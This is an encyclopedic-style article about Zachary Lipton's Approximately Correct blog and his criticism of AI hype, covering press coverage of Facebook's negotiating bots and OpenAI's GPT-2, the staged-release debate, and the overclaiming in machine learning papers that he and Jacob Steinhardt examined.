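# Zachary Lipton's Approximately Correct blog and his criticism of AI hype

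## The blog and the 2017 essay on AI misinformation

Approximately Correct is a blog about machine learning and its effects on society. Machine learning, a term Zachary Lipton often prefers to "AI", covers methods by which computers fit a model to data instead of following hand-written rules. Lipton started the blog as a doctoral student in computer science. It gained a large audience in 2017 with an essay on what he called the AI misinformation epidemic, the spread of false or misleading accounts of AI among people who are very interested in the subject but know little about it. More broadly, he criticized AI hype, meaning claims about AI's abilities, promise or dangers that go beyond the evidence. Lipton has since become an executive at Abridge, a company that sells medical AI.

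Lipton comes from New Rochelle, New York, and plays jazz saxophone. After an undergraduate degree at Columbia University, he took up machine learning for the intellectual challenge. He completed his doctorate at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) in 2017, and Carnegie Mellon University then hired him as an assistant professor. He still writes for people outside his specialty. ACMI Lab's *Zachary Lipton*, his Carnegie Mellon lab's page about him, lists the blog alongside *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free interactive textbook he co-wrote, which has reached millions of readers.

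Some accounts date the start of the blog to March 2017. It can't have started later, since by the end of that month Lipton was already writing about its founding in the past tense. He originally wanted to write about how machine learning affects people, for instance when it takes over their jobs or makes decisions about them, rather than about misinformation. He thought too few academics had either the interest or the talent to explain such things to the public.

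### The argument of the essay

Lipton posted *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* on Approximately Correct in late March 2017. He began by defending much of the growing interest in machine learning. Google searches for the term had risen nearly fivefold in five years, and more than 300 students had enrolled in UCSD's graduate courses on recommender systems and neural networks. Computers had become far better at recognizing images and speech, and he expected machine learning to reach into as many parts of the economy as the internet had. Even small technical advances could have immediate practical effects. His complaint was that most people could not tell the important developments in AI from the nonsense.

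By Lipton's account, the trouble started when enthusiasm spread far beyond the small group who knew the state of the field. Many people in business and the general public knew that something important was happening in machine learning, but not what it was. They wanted stories about it, though they could not judge whether those stories were accurate. Few academics would write them, and few journalists knew the technology well enough to write them faithfully. Opportunists wrote them instead, some from outside journalism and others good professional writers who were out of their depth.

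His best evidence for the demand came from his experience as a student blogging for KDnuggets, a data science website. He found that articles on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) attracted about ten times as many readers as other data science stories, all else being equal. The ratio is plausible, though he gave it as a rough personal observation and published no traffic figures. It measures readers' interest in deep learning rather than the accuracy of the articles, and a careful writer would have gained as many extra readers as a charlatan. His argument that demand leads to misinformation therefore also depends on his claim that readers cannot tell the two apart and so do not reward care.

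Lipton offered what he called clues for that half. First, widely shared lists of AI influencers (people with a large following on AI, whether or not they have expertise in it) consisted mostly of people with no discernible contribution to the field, and he complained that even IBM, which should have known better, had published such a list. Second, educated people who learned what he did for a living quickly asked him about the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. Third, journalism had hardly improved although the subject had become familiar. The first clue is the strongest because anyone can check the listed names against publication records, though Lipton named none of the people he had in mind. The second is evidence of what one researcher's acquaintances had heard about, and the third restates what Lipton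 was trying to show.

The only example of bad journalism that Lipton discussed in any detail was a Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd about Elon Musk, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and the prospect of an AI apocalypse. In the essay he called it "a masterclass in low-quality, opportunistic journalism" but did not explain why. A reader named David, who thought the article was pretty good, asked in the comments what was wrong with it. Lipton answered that Dowd had made developments in AI look like products of two men's personalities, had failed to separate scientific work from prophecy, and had told readers nothing about what machine learning does or how it might affect them. David replied that explaining those effects was not the point of the article. He was right about that, since a magazine can write about powerful people and their quarrels without explaining machine learning. Lipton's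 complaint about prophecy is harder to dismiss, because a profile can report its subjects' predictions and also tell readers how much evidence supports them.

Lipton also explained why misinformation about AI should worry people outside the field. Popular writers routinely caricature string theory and particle physics, but he thought this fairly harmless because particle physics was not about to change employment or free speech. Machine learning might change both, he argued, and a public that misunderstood it could not regulate it sensibly.

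He presented all this as an introduction. The problem had seemed too large for a single post, so he announced a series of four:

- one on AI influencers, including real researchers with outsize influence and self-appointed experts who are famous mainly for being famous;
- one on futurists, whose ideas he found mostly vague and impossible to test, and whom the press nevertheless seated beside working scientists;
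- one on the press, with its habits of mixing real and fictional technology, exaggerating the likeness between neural networks and brains, and offering expert opinions without expertise;
- one on the dangers of misinformation to politics and regulation.

Lipton followed his plan only loosely. He soon wrote a follow-up to clarify points in his outline, according to *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (April 2017), a news item on InfoQ, a site for software developers. Of the four subjects, he visibly pursued the press. By 2018 he had also targeted an uncritical account of the AI church of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars. That case concerns the futurists as much as the press, which may partly explain why single articles suited him better than the division he had announced.

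### What readers objected to

The essay drew more than 36,000 readers in three days. Lipton was a graduate student, and the essay outlined posts he had not yet written. The large readership fits his own account of a ready audience for stories about AI. Some readers noticed how little the essay contained. One blogger, in a post headed *Link: Zachary C. Lipton on AI Misinformation Epidemic*, thought the topic important but admitted that announcing a plan to write sounded "surprisingly lame". A commenter on the essay told Lipton that he had only announced what he was going to say.

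One commenter accused Lipton of exaggerating the problem, arguing that journalists consistently distinguish narrow AI, which does particular tasks, from general AI, which would match people at all kinds of tasks, and that the public needs no other distinction. Lipton "flatly" disagreed. He replied that there was far more misinformation than good coverage and called most of the coverage rubbish, though he praised Jack Clark, formerly of Bloomberg, and Katyanna Quach of the Register, and acknowledged that Cade Metz of Wired had improved. He compared the situation to the 2008 crash, saying the financial press had failed to explain the derivatives market beforehand and struggled to explain it even afterwards.

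Lipton has the stronger argument on one point. A reporter can strictly distinguish narrow from general AI and still badly mislead readers about a narrow system. InfoQ gave the example that building a prediction service takes orders of magnitude more work than paying for a ready-made one, which is hard to convey to a general reader. A manager who misses that difference will make bad decisions even if they have never believed in a thinking machine. But Lipton and the commenter had only opposing impressions of how much of the coverage is rubbish.

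Another reader wrote that Lipton might be right, "but no quantitative analysis is provided", and wanted to see AI compared with other subjects on which misinformation has social and political effects. A self-described amateur in machine learning hoped that the later posts would supply the detail. Lipton answered many of his critics in the thread, but he did not answer this objection. It is the most damaging one, because "epidemic" is a claim about quantity and change over time. To support it, he would have needed a sample of articles, a standard for calling one misleading, and an earlier period for comparison. The essay has none of these, though it does give a believable account of why bad coverage would pay.

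A commenter from what he called a dull and well-trodden profession doubted that the press treated AI worse than other fields. He said most journalists are generalists who cover medicine, law, economics and the natural sciences with about the same rigor, and that coverage of AI had only recently grown large enough for its experts to notice and despair. Stephen Downes, who comments on learning and technology on his own website, responded similarly that people in any branch of technology would recognize the problems on Lipton's list, such as influencers who jump on a new technology and use their contacts to get a book out of it. The string theory comparison is a partial answer, since it gives a reason to care more about AI than about physics, but not more than about medicine, where bad reporting can also hurt people. If Downes and the commenter are right, Lipton was wrong to treat the failure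 as peculiar to his field, and it is more widespread than he thought.

Lipton's largest concession was about the conduct of academics. A reader pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had described the computations in a neural network as "thoughts", and that overstatement was common in paper abstracts and in the blog posts of large research groups. Lipton agreed that academics shared the blame. He had several times seen researchers who were restrained in their formal work start companies with names like "BrainMind" and decorate them with pictures of neurons. But he insisted that the press still had to get to the truth, just as the guilt of bankers in the financial crisis did not excuse the television hosts who had cheered them on. The concession changes his diagnosis more than he acknowledged, because in the essay he had presented academics mainly as people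 who speak too little, and he now accepted that some speak up and make things worse. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt later criticized the same fault in research papers.

The rudest reply came from someone who had done graduate research in AI decades earlier. He recalled that researchers in the 1970s had won grants by promising chess programs that would beat grandmasters within five years and universal translators within ten. He said the field had earned its bad press, and that Lipton's generation should stop whining and enjoy the exposure, which would bring in money. Lipton did not dispute the history. He replied that the hype was in many ways good for researchers in the short run, because startups paid high salaries and the professors they hired away left openings for younger people. He felt no pity for his colleagues or himself, but he was concerned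 for the public. He thought the stakes had changed since the 1970s, when machine learning had been only an idea, because by 2017 algorithms were choosing people's news.

### Pay, difficulty and old stories

Speaking to a newspaper in 2018, Lipton called for better training for journalists and more integrity. He expected his blog to have little effect, comparing it to a pebble in a fast river. By then, social media troubled him more than reporters' technical ignorance, because it let self-declared influencers build careers on paraphrasing Elon Musk.

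Joanne McNeil, a writer on emerging technologies who also mocks Terminator-style articles, thought it unfair to blame journalists alone. She argued that reporters earn too little, compared with AI researchers, to produce the patient work researchers ask of them, and that few outlets want nuanced pieces or employ editors who could handle them. Hype often benefits researchers, she added, but only hurts critical writers. She suggested that researchers who want better coverage pool their money and found a publication that pays writers for the time it takes. Lipton had made part of this argument himself in the comments on his essay. He wrote that most people with a decent grasp of machine learning receive enormous salaries, so newspapers struggle to train competent reporters and to keep them. Clark, the first journalist he praised, had already left Bloomberg for the AI company OpenAI. Training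 alone will not prevent such departures and may even speed them up. McNeil's proposal is also awkward, because a magazine funded by AI researchers would have to report critically on its patrons.

InfoQ attributed the misinformation to the difficulty of the subject and blamed no one. A writer can describe and draw a program that follows fixed steps, but many machine learning methods rest on probability, statistics and high-dimensional spaces, which no one can explain to an average reader in a news article. The same item noted that research papers, courses and open-source software were freely available to anyone who wanted to learn, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public lacks sources. Learning from this sound information took weeks of study, however, while a reader could finish a story about an apocalypse in ten minutes.

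Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who was then a professor at the Australian National University, doubted that anyone could eliminate hype in AI journalism. She argued that for thousands of years people have told stories about lifeless things coming to life, and that those stories shape how they understand new machines. In her view, hype expresses hopes and fears, and experts are too quick to dismiss how their research makes people feel. Lipton accepted that speculation has its place and can motivate research, but he wanted a firmer boundary between speculation and reports of actual work.

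Earlier press coverage of computers partly supports Bell. When the US Army's ENIAC computer met the press in 1946, journalists called it an "electronic brain" and a wizard. The British physicist Douglas Hartree tried to temper the excitement with a sober description in the journal Nature. The London Times drew on his article for a story with "An Electronic Brain" in its headline. Hartree wrote to the editor to protest that the machine was no substitute for human thought, but the nickname persisted. In 1958 the New York Times told its readers that the perceptron, a simple early learning machine, would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Both examples predate online traffic, so it cannot be the root cause of AI hype, though it can reward hype and, as Lipton noticed with the influencers, let many more people make a living from it.

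Lipton was not the first of his contemporaries to complain about AI hype. The psychologist Gary Marcus had warned in 2013 that inflated expectations could end in another "AI winter", a collapse in funding after disappointment, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked hysteria about AI's future in 2017. Lipton worried less about funding than about the public's attention going to the wrong things.

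Later critics tried to make the complaint more specific. In 2022 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan listed eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism. Editors can check articles against such a list before publication, and others can use it to count how often each pitfall occurs, which the list itself does not show.

Marcus returned to the subject in 2019 with an essay whose title, *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, closely echoes Lipton's. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, ran an extract, which suggests how far the worry had spread. Marcus's example was a technology story that hyped a physics result, though the result held only for a simplified version of the problem, with objects of identical mass. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published a detailed critique. Judging by retweets, which he admitted were a crude measure, he guessed that readers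 of the original story might outnumber readers of the critique by 75 to 1 or more. Like Lipton's tenfold figure, this is an estimate by an interested party, but it concerns a different problem. Lipton hoped that more sober voices would improve matters, while Marcus found that a sober critique can be well received and still reach only a small fraction of the original story's readers. Besides the media, Marcus blamed many of AI's own leading figures, who he wrote had "fanned the flames of hype" for decades.

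## How company announcements become AI news

In February 2019 Lipton explained more fully why weak stories about AI spread. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, a post about OpenAI and its text generator GPT-2, he described demand-driven news, which outlets publish because an audience is waiting for it, whether or not anything important has happened. He thought news ought to depend on supply, since no one can report an event that didn't happen. But there is always an audience for AI, as there is for Bitcoin and the Kardashians, and publishers don't want to waste it.

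Publishers therefore press journalists for more stories, and the journalists turn to the research blogs of famous corporate labs, which Lipton called "a just-reliable-enough source of stories to keep the presses running". A post from DeepMind or Facebook usually describes real experiments, so a hurried reporter can repeat it with little risk of printing something wholly invented. In Lipton's view, this lets the companies push any narrative they like.

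He had already complained about such blogs in an August 2017 Register article, *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*. He said their writers might be smart and well-meaning but produced something with "the look and feel of journalism" while making little effort to be objective about their patrons' work. At the time, Facebook was advertising for an AI editor to run "editorial strategy and campaigns" about its advances.

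One reader of the 2019 post doubted that the audience is already waiting for AI news. The reader argued that most people who read about the Kardashians never search for them, but see a headline and click on it. If that is also true of AI, publishers create much of the demand they appear to serve. Lipton's explanation mostly still holds, because publishers earn the same money from a click either way, but editors are then more to blame than the phrase "demand-driven" implies.

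### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

The Register had interviewed Lipton about a story that began with a real experiment. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave two software agents a set of five to seven books, hats and balls to divide. Each agent valued the objects differently and could not see the other's values. Each agent could score up to ten points, but both scored zero if they failed to agree.

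The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It learned fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward, to train the agent against a partner. The reward depended on the deal, not the wording. When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the two drifted away from English, so the team kept the partner fixed as an imitator of people and regularly retrained the learning agent on human dialogues. As an example of the drift, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

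The researchers called this "divergence from human language" in their paper. Facebook's blog post *Deal or no deal* added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The most sensational claim in the later headlines therefore came from Facebook's own publicity.

The blog post also overstated the agents' skill. Facebook wrote that people sometimes walk away without a deal, whereas its model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". Yet when Lewis and colleagues tested their best agent against people, only 57.2% of the dialogues ended in agreement, compared with 80.1% between two people. When the agent did get a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to its human partner's 7.1. A reporter who relied on the blog post would have learned that the agent bargained hard, but not that it often failed to reach a deal. This discrepancy is better evidence for Lipton's complaint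 about company blogs than the invented language is.

The panic came six weeks after the announcement, and Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces how it grew. On July 14 the design site Co.Design published an article asking whether anyone should stop AI from inventing languages. It quoted a garbled exchange between two bots and correctly reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English. Later that month Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarreled in public over whether AI was dangerous. On July 29 the website Inquisitr used the exchange to evoke Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and much of the Indian press copied IANS. IANS also claimed that the incident had happened days after the quarrel, although Facebook had published its work more than a month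 before the quarrel.

By August 1 the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph had all run the story, which rested on one blog post from June, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). The researchers had changed the experiment, but many outlets reported that Facebook had shut the system down. A company spokesperson told eWEEK, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers had stopped the agents' drift from English because it was not what they had set out to study. Batra protested that changing an experiment's parameters was not the same as "unplugging" AI, as Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) reported. Some outlets explained the change in language correctly under an inaccurate headline. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after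 AI invents own language*, for example, quoted Batra saying that the agents had no reward for keeping to English.

Lipton told the Register that the bots were statistical models, "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles, or your shoes". Gizmodo also debunked the panic in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017), but the article called the project a "generative adversarial network", a technique in which one network learns to fool another. The paper on the project describes no such technique. Even a skeptical reporter repeated this kind of mistake, which supports Lipton's earlier claim that few journalists know the technology well enough to write about it.

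Nothing new had happened at Facebook in late July, so this is an almost pure case of demand-driven news. It fits less well with Lipton's idea that companies can push any narrative they like, because Facebook supplied the phrase about a language, but websites copying one another turned it into a story that embarrassed the company.

### GPT-2 and the withheld model

OpenAI had more control over its own announcement. It emailed details of GPT-2 to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time, and their reports appeared together on February 14, 2019. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called this embargo standard practice but concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, intentionally or not. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model early but no researcher he knew of had.

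GPT-2 is a language model, a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can generate text by choosing likely next words. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model could stay coherent for a page or more. The company also acknowledged that getting a good sample took several tries, that only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

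OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, its training code and its data. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. Wired called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public" in a headline, and the Guardian told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. OpenAI's representatives later said they had not known the model to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe.

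Lipton asked why any of this was news. His technical argument began with what language models do. They calculate the probability of a passage by multiplying together the probability of each word, given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Researchers had been training ever larger language models and then adapting them to other tasks. In 2018 the AllenNLP group released ELMo, which pairs a model that predicts the next word with one that predicts the previous word, and it set records on several language tasks. Google's BERT followed. It used a neural network design called the Transformer and learned to fill in missing words. That December Google's Magenta team applied the Transformer to piano music. Lipton, a musician who seldom likes computer-generated music, was surprised by how coherent the pieces were. For GPT-2, OpenAI applied the same tools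 to a large new collection of text and got more coherent writing. Lipton found the results "interesting but not surprising", and expected any of tens of equally strong laboratories to take a similar step within a month or two. OpenAI also presented GPT-2 as a continuation of earlier work, calling it a direct scale-up of a previous model, with over ten times the parameters and data.

Lipton had considered fake text a real risk since 2015, when he trained neural networks to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He thought OpenAI's worry might be sincere. But Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused the company of using danger as clickbait, and Lipton gave her some credit. He did so because OpenAI had a history of promoting immature work through its blog. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and the former reporter whom Lipton had praised in 2017, defended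 the company in that dispute.

Lipton was puzzled that OpenAI withheld the model, and asked what this achieved if other laboratories could soon build the same thing. A commenter named Kaj replied that OpenAI had already answered this. The company had written that it knew others could reproduce the results, but hoped to limit how many organizations would release such a model at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. It described the decision as an experiment and compared it to debates about publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity.

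Lipton replied that trying to address a question is not the same as answering it convincingly. He repeated that withholding this one model achieved nothing, and added that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. Kaj's argument about OpenAI's assumptions was stronger. The company never claimed to be the only laboratory that could do the work, and a delay can be useful even when everyone knows it will end. Whether this one was useful depended on how long it lasted and what people did with the time.

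Another reader, Bruce, directed a center for communication and health at Northwestern University and had published on machine learning in the 1980s. He admitted that he had partly fallen for the hype and thanked Lipton for correcting him. But he had not known that computers could write long, coherent passages, and he suggested that experts like Lipton had forgotten how remarkable the output was. Lipton agreed that the public should know the state of the art, but he didn't think they should learn it from a splashy press release mixed with a vague policy agenda.

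Bruce's objection shows a weakness in Lipton's test of what counts as news. Lipton asked whether GPT-2 surprised people who followed the research, but newspaper reporters write for people who don't. They can reasonably cover several years of steady progress as one story when outsiders first see the result. This would justify an article about machines that write, but not one about an apocalypse.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell came to a similar view by trying the software. Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, called one of the "too dangerous" headlines overwrought. She then prompted a half-size version of GPT-2 with the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and it produced a confident-sounding paragraph of medical nonsense with links to two real papers on unrelated subjects. She wrote that she began to understand OpenAI's hesitation. But she had needed several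 attempts to get a passage that good, and it still contradicted itself.

### What the delay achieved

Other groups soon tried to build the model themselves. Connor Leahy trained one with 1.5 billion parameters, using at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and at first mistakenly believed he had matched GPT-2. His *Addendum* compares the two by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On a test called LAMBADA, Leahy's model scored 109.47 and GPT-2 scored 8.63. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest one OpenAI had released, and he decided not to publish it.

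In August 2019, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a language model, although neither had worked on language modeling before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They adapted the code of Grover, a model of the same type that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had revealed in May. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They defended the release by arguing that many others could do the same and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

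OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, also from August, reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its model. Lipton's forecast of a month or two was somewhat too short but basically right. But the replications support it less than they seem to, because the groups already knew what OpenAI had built and how well it worked. Following a published method is easier than arriving at it independently, though Leahy's failure shows that following this one still took skill.

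The delay brought modest gains. OpenAI influenced how other laboratories published, at least for a few months. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and the startup AI21 Labs also held back their larger models. OpenAI's research partners used the time to study GPT-2. At Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

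OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also cited a Cornell survey that gave the full model a credibility rating of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size model, which had been public since August, so by the end OpenAI was withholding very little. The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the caution was justified, because the staged release may have worked or few people may have wanted to misuse GPT-2.

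Lipton was largely right that GPT-2 was not special when it appeared, but he said much less about where the research was heading, beyond remarking that the whole field was already on the same path. OpenAI wrote in February 2019 that it expected performance to keep improving with more computing power and data, and it went on to build larger GPT models and ChatGPT. The path that made GPT-2 look routine to Lipton turned out to be one of the most consequential in computing. Some of the journalists he mocked had picked an important subject, though they described it badly.

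GPT-2 soon became ordinary. By June 2024, anyone could train a model of its class for about $20, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, and much larger models were openly available. Clark, who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision that year and compared AI forecasting to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. The Brown students' copy of OpenAI's training data was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

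### Studies of AI coverage

In a 2018 study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analyzed 760 articles from UK news outlets. Their sample is a better guide to how the press usually covers AI than two notorious stories. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products or announcements, and people from industry made up 33% of the sources. One of Lipton's readers had asked for this sort of count in 2017, and it supports his claim that companies supply much of the material for AI news.

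Brennen and his colleagues did not test the rest of Lipton's argument. They did not measure how many readers wanted articles about new products, and such articles may be accurate. A researcher would need to compare traffic with what editors choose to publish to show that demand drives coverage, and check the articles against the underlying research to show that this produces misinformation.

Nielsen has since concluded that AI coverage is mostly led by industry and mostly positive. These findings fit together because when a product launch prompts an article and the company's staff explain it, the reporter starts with the company's reasons for enthusiasm and has to look elsewhere for doubts. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues have reviewed 30 studies of how the media represent AI, which provide much broader evidence than one country's press in one year.

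Nielsen's conclusion supports Lipton's complaint about company blogs more than his complaint about apocalyptic journalism. The killer robots in the Facebook and GPT-2 headlines made those stories memorable, but such headlines aren't typical if most AI coverage is favorable. Readers are more likely to encounter hype in the kind of article that Facebook's June 2017 blog post could lead to, one that describes a clever negotiator without mentioning its many failed deals.

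## Overclaiming inside research papers

Lipton thought researchers exaggerated in their papers as well as on company blogs. In 2017 he conceded to a commenter that academics shared the blame for AI hype. In July 2018 he and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher then at Stanford University, wrote *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* for a debate workshop at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. The paper, which Lipton also posted on his blog, describes how academics contributed to the hype.

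Lipton and Steinhardt criticized specific papers, including their own. The others were mostly by established researchers they admired, since a student would have found it harder to respond. They also wrote that a paper could have one of these faults and still be good. Anyone can check their examples, but hand-picked examples can't show how common a fault is.

### Four bad habits

Researchers often present a guess as an explanation. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. They wrote that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in those signals' distribution as the network learns. They never chose among the many ways to measure this change, so no one could tell whether their explanation was true. Other researchers soon repeated it as well known, though some later research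 suggests it is wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt preferred how the inventors of dropout, another training technique, had handled a guess. The inventors compared dropout to sexual reproduction at some length, but kept the comparison in a section headed "Motivation".

Researchers also credit improvements to the wrong cause. A team may change several parts of a system at once and credit the better score to the most impressive change. An ablation study can show which change helped by removing one part at a time and measuring again. Gábor Melis and colleagues reexamined a series of language models whose inventors had attributed their gains to complicated new designs. They found that the gains had come from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. When they tuned every model equally carefully, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, scored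 best.

Lipton and Steinhardt took the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer to describe mathematics that impresses or obscures instead of clarifying. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that one of his papers needed more equations because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. The best-known example in *Troubling Trends* is Adam, a popular method for adjusting a network's parameters. Its inventors reported strong experimental results and added a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, in which any low point is also the lowest. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem didn't cover the method's main use, and other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. People kept using Adam, which suggests that their trust in it had never depended on the theorem.

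The last habit is misuse of language. One form is the suggestive definition, which gives a technical result a name that implies more than anyone has shown. In 2017 a team reported "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". Their program made few errors on test images drawn from the same source as its training images. Dermatologists see patients in many different circumstances and have to cope when those change, so the program had matched them at only one narrow task.

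Researchers also overload terms that already have an exact meaning. In statistics, covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. Ioffe and Szegedy used the term for any change in the inputs. By 2018 their paper was the first result on Google Scholar for "covariate shift", so a student who searched for the term would find their looser usage first.

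Suitcase words pack several meanings together. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky coined the phrase for words such as "consciousness", and Lipton had already examined another, "interpretable", in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. He found that some meant transparency, that a person can understand how the model works, while others meant that someone could explain a decision afterwards. Transparency itself could mean that a person can follow the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure behaves predictably. Many researchers assumed that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, were interpretable and neural networks were not. Lipton replied that nobody can follow a linear model with enough inputs, and that a compact network may be easier to understand. He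 also warned that a plausible explanation after the fact may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term and show that the model meets the definition.

### Testing whether machines had read the text

"Reading comprehension" was another of the suggestive names on Lipton and Steinhardt's list. It had once been a grand challenge for AI, and by 2018 it meant getting good scores on particular datasets. That August, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, examined what those scores measured. In each test, a model gets a passage and a question about it, and supposedly has to combine the two. Kaushik, a student at Carnegie Mellon, and Lipton used five popular datasets:

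- bAbI, 20 sets of artificial stories and questions generated from templates, with a vocabulary of only 150 words;
- the Children's Book Test, which gives 20 sentences from a book and asks for a word missing from the next sentence, with ten choices;
- CNN, which asks for a name missing from the summary of a news article, with codes in place of all the names;
- Who-did-What, which asks for a person missing from the first sentence of one news article and supplies another article about the same events;
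- SQuAD, more than 100,000 questions written by people, each with an answer that appears word for word in the passage.

They then shuffled the questions in one version of each dataset, so that only the passage could help. In another, they scrambled the passages or replaced them with gibberish that still contained the possible answers. They ran recent, strong models on all the versions.

| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
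|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's books, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What, strict version | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

A random guess on the Children's Book Test would be right 10% of the time, so a model that scored over 50% without the story got a lot of information from the question alone. For missing prepositions, an older type of model scored slightly higher without the story (56.9%) than with it (55.2%). People can often fill in a missing preposition from its sentence too, so answering without the story is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the model can follow a story.

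On bAbI, models that never saw the real question scored at least 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. On one task, such a model got 60%, while the model with all the information got only 39%. On another, both scored 100%, so that task can't be a test of answering questions.

SQuAD and CNN held up much better. The models needed both the question and the passage, and Kaushik and Lipton praised the design of both datasets. But the models may not have needed much of the passage. An earlier analysis of the CNN questions, which *Troubling Trends* cites, found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of them and that only 2% required several sentences.

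Kaushik and Lipton overstated one result themselves. They wrote in their abstract that only the last of the 20 sentences in the children's stories was needed for "comparably accurate prediction". This was true for names, where accuracy was nearly the same (22.8% against 22.6%), but for common nouns it fell from 31.6% to 24.8%. They also used a much weaker model than the one in the table, and a better model might have got more out of the earlier sentences. The exaggeration was in the abstract, which is the part most people read. In the body of the paper, they limited the claim to some models and most categories.

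The experiment is good evidence that a high score doesn't prove a model can read, at least on the weaker datasets. It is little guide to what machines could learn to do, since it concerns the tests and models of 2018. The flaw it exposed also turned up elsewhere. According to Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, researchers found in 2019 that BERT, Google's language model, owed its results on a test of understanding arguments to accidental statistical cues in the data. Thais, a researcher at Columbia University, considers it hype to say that a model understands language when it has scored well on a multiple-choice test.

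### Why it happens, and how much

Lipton and Steinhardt followed their own advice and labeled their account of the causes as speculation. They suspected that researchers with strong results feel free to attach weak arguments to them. Conference reviewers may let this pass because researchers can submit a rejected paper to the next conference without fixing its faults. The field had also grown quickly since about 2012, leaving fewer experienced reviewers for each paper, and newcomers are easier to impress with a new design or an irrelevant theorem. Kaushik and Lipton added that researchers who introduce a new dataset may improve their chances of publication by leaving out tests that would show it to be easy.

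The growth has continued. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted about 4,500 accepted papers in 2024 at NeurIPS, another leading conference, compared with fewer than 100 in 1987. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers in many sciences post papers before peer review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, said AI tools were helping to drive the increase and announced a limit of two submissions per person each month from October 1, 2026, which he called a stopgap. Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

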